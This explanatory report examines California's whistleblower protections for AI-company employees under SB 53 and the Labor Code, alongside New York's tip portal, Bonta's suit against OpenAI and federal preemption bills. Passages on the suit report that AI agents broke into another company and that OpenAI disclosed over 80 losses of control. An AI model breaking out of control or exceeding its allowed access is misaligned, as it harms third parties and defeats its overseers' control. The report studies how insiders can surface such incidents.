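On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who knew of dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct at AI companies to contact her office (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes the complaints through a secure, confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. This arrangement is close to the dedicated hotline or office that Bullock and Arnold had proposed to California's working group.

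Two months later James created a unit to enforce AI safety laws and give technical help to investigators across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It appears to be the first state enforcement team that works only on AI, and James was still hiring lawyers for it in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

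Section 1102.5 would probably protect a California employee who reports a violation of law through the New York portal, since it covers disclosures to a government agency and does not expressly require the agency to be Californian. Using the portal to warn about a danger that breaks no law would be riskier, because section 1107.1 refers to "the Attorney General", and a court would be unlikely to read that as including New York's.

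### What can he do about a danger?

The Attorney General lacks a clear mandate over dangers that break no law, and the Institute for Law & AI says the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. The Attorney General also cannot extend SB 53 to more companies himself. An earlier version of the bill would have let him change which developers it covered by regulation, but the legislature removed this power in September 2025, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature.

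Bonta's suit against OpenAI suggests that his older powers go further than this implies. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the nuisance claim as an argument that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online. Neither claim needs a law written for AI, and the word "unfair" lets him challenge conduct that no more specific law forbids.

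He wants the court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The orders would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties, unless the court counted a very large number of violations.

The suit is weaker evidence of how he would respond to a private warning from a tester. He sued after agents had broken into another company and OpenAI had publicly admitted it. When a tester warns him, there might be no victim yet, no public statement to challenge as misleading, and no news coverage. No court has ruled on his claims.

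If Bonta wins, his case could also help employees who are not covered by SB 53's danger rule. Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of any state statute, including the Unfair Competition Law. An engineer who reported reckless testing could argue that she reasonably believed it was an unfair practice, and she would not need to show a risk to more than 50 people. Her employer would answer that this reading makes the limits in SB 53 pointless. A court might well agree with the employer, but a win for the state would make her argument much stronger.

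California's financial stake in AI might make an employee doubt that the state will confront these companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), a report in August found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which is some evidence that the doubt is exaggerated.

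### Why the state needs insiders

Bonta first served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint describes the company's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen partly redacted outside messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites the news site CyberScoop. Bonta also wrote that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, the Associated Press reported.

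OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, gave a different account. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, and that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. A judge may have to decide who is right about the subpoenas.

One informed employee could make a large difference in a dispute like this. An investigator who doesn't know what records a company keeps has to write broad demands, and the company can answer them with general documents. An engineer who has used the monitoring system could tell the investigator which log to ask for by name, and for which dates. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she reasonably believed that the log disclosed a violation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 gives no such protection to the outside firms that test models.

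Press accounts of the case do not credit employees with exposing the incidents. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI itself. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. An employee may have tipped off the state in confidence. But the delays suggest that people inside these companies knew about incidents weeks before outsiders did, and whistleblower protection was supposed to help close that gap.

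### Surviving retaliation

A covered employee whose company punishes her can ask a court for a quick order to stop it. Luskin noted that she can file in the county where the violation happened, where she lives or where the company does business, which should spare her the expense of suing in a distant court. But Luskin also criticised the legislature for not setting a deadline for bringing a claim, and expected the law's many qualifications to make lawsuits long and expensive.

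Companies have been preparing for such lawsuits. Mondaq's guide for chief lawyers advises them to review their employment practices insurance, which typically covers claims by staff. If an insurer pays for the defence, a company can fight a long case more easily than the employee can. The company may worry more about having to explain the dismissal in public than about the money.

A whistleblower's relatives may also face retaliation, which section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids but SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gap could strongly discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

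### Employees who spoke publicly

The insiders whose warnings became best known in 2025 and 2026 mostly spoke publicly, and California's whistleblower laws gave them little or no protection for doing so.

In September 2026, current and former Anthropic employees posted on social media that they thought AI poses an existential danger. According to TheWrap, the posts came before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI companies should slow down, though that doesn't show they caused his warning. A social media post is not a protected disclosure under section 1102.5 or section 1107.1, so the current employees had to rely on Anthropic's promise about safety concerns and its reluctance to be seen punishing them.

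More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter in the spring of 2026 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work. They argued that the contract's broad wording left few enforceable limits on how the military could use Google's AI (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Pichai is a permitted recipient under both laws because he has authority over all of them, but the signatories objected to a policy and did not report a violation. SB 53 would hardly have helped either, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Their numbers protected them more than either law did, since Google could not easily dismiss 600 people at once.

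In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's subpoenas to advocacy groups. He said he was doing so "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to The Decoder, and wrote that the company should avoid tactics that made it a frightening power. SB 53 was not yet in effect, and it would not have covered his criticism anyway, because he was writing about legal tactics rather than a catastrophic risk.

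In April 2025, Page Hedley and nine other former OpenAI employees publicly asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to move control of its technology from a nonprofit to a for-profit business, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had asked OpenAI for information the year before, but it would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Such silence is normal for prosecutors and may protect a case, but a whistleblower who has risked her career may never learn whether anyone read her report. SB 53 entitles her to monthly updates if she uses a large developer's internal channel, but not if she writes to the Attorney General.

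### The first annual summary

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about covered employees' reports under the new sections. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or a covered employee's confidentiality (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

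The summary will cover only some uses of the law. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, it includes only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, not those still awaiting review. Because it is about covered employees' reports under the new chapter, it may also omit a report from an engineer outside the safety teams who uses section 1102.5 to report that her company ignored its own framework. The Attorney General does not have to count reports that employees make inside their companies or to federal authorities.

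The confidentiality rule could keep the Attorney General from disclosing much of the remaining information about whistleblowers' reports. If only four people have reported, and all work for the same company, even a short description of what they reported might identify them, so the Attorney General could reasonably disclose only the total number of reports.

A low total would also be hard to interpret. It might mean that companies fix problems internally, that few dangers reach the threshold, or that employees are afraid or don't know their rights. Lawsuits will not quickly reveal which explanation is correct, because a dispute that goes to private arbitration may never become public. A more useful summary would add how long officials took to review each report, how many reports they referred to another agency, and whether any company changed its conduct as a result. The statute does not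 require these details, but it does not prevent the Attorney General from including them in a form that protects the employees.

### Could federal law displace these rights?

In November 2025 Bonta joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general who opposed a plan to use the annual defence bill to override state laws on AI risks (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The next month President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect as planned a few weeks later.

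A bill in Congress would be a more direct threat. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They later split the draft into separate bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

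A federal ban on AI-specific state laws would probably affect California's two whistleblower laws differently. Section 1102.5 is an unlikely target because it applies to every industry. It also protects employees who report federal violations, so if Congress replaced SB 53's transparency duties with similar federal ones, a California employee who reported a breach of the new duties should still have protection.

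Section 1107.1 is more exposed because it applies only to frontier developers. California could argue that it regulates how companies treat their staff, not how they build models. However, Saxena's list of the laws that the draft would leave alone includes privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws and state rules on how people use AI, but not employment law. If a court decided that the draft overrode section 1107.1 too, covered employees would lose their protection for warning about dangers that break no law.

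The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Obernolte co-sponsors, could fill that gap. The bill counts a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety as a violation, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September 2026, Senator Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November.

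Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, since a Republican president would have to sign it. If Congress passed the whistleblower bill along with the override, many employees would have broader rights than they have under SB 53. Passing the override alone could leave California's safety researchers with only the protection they had in 2025 for warning about a danger that breaks no law.
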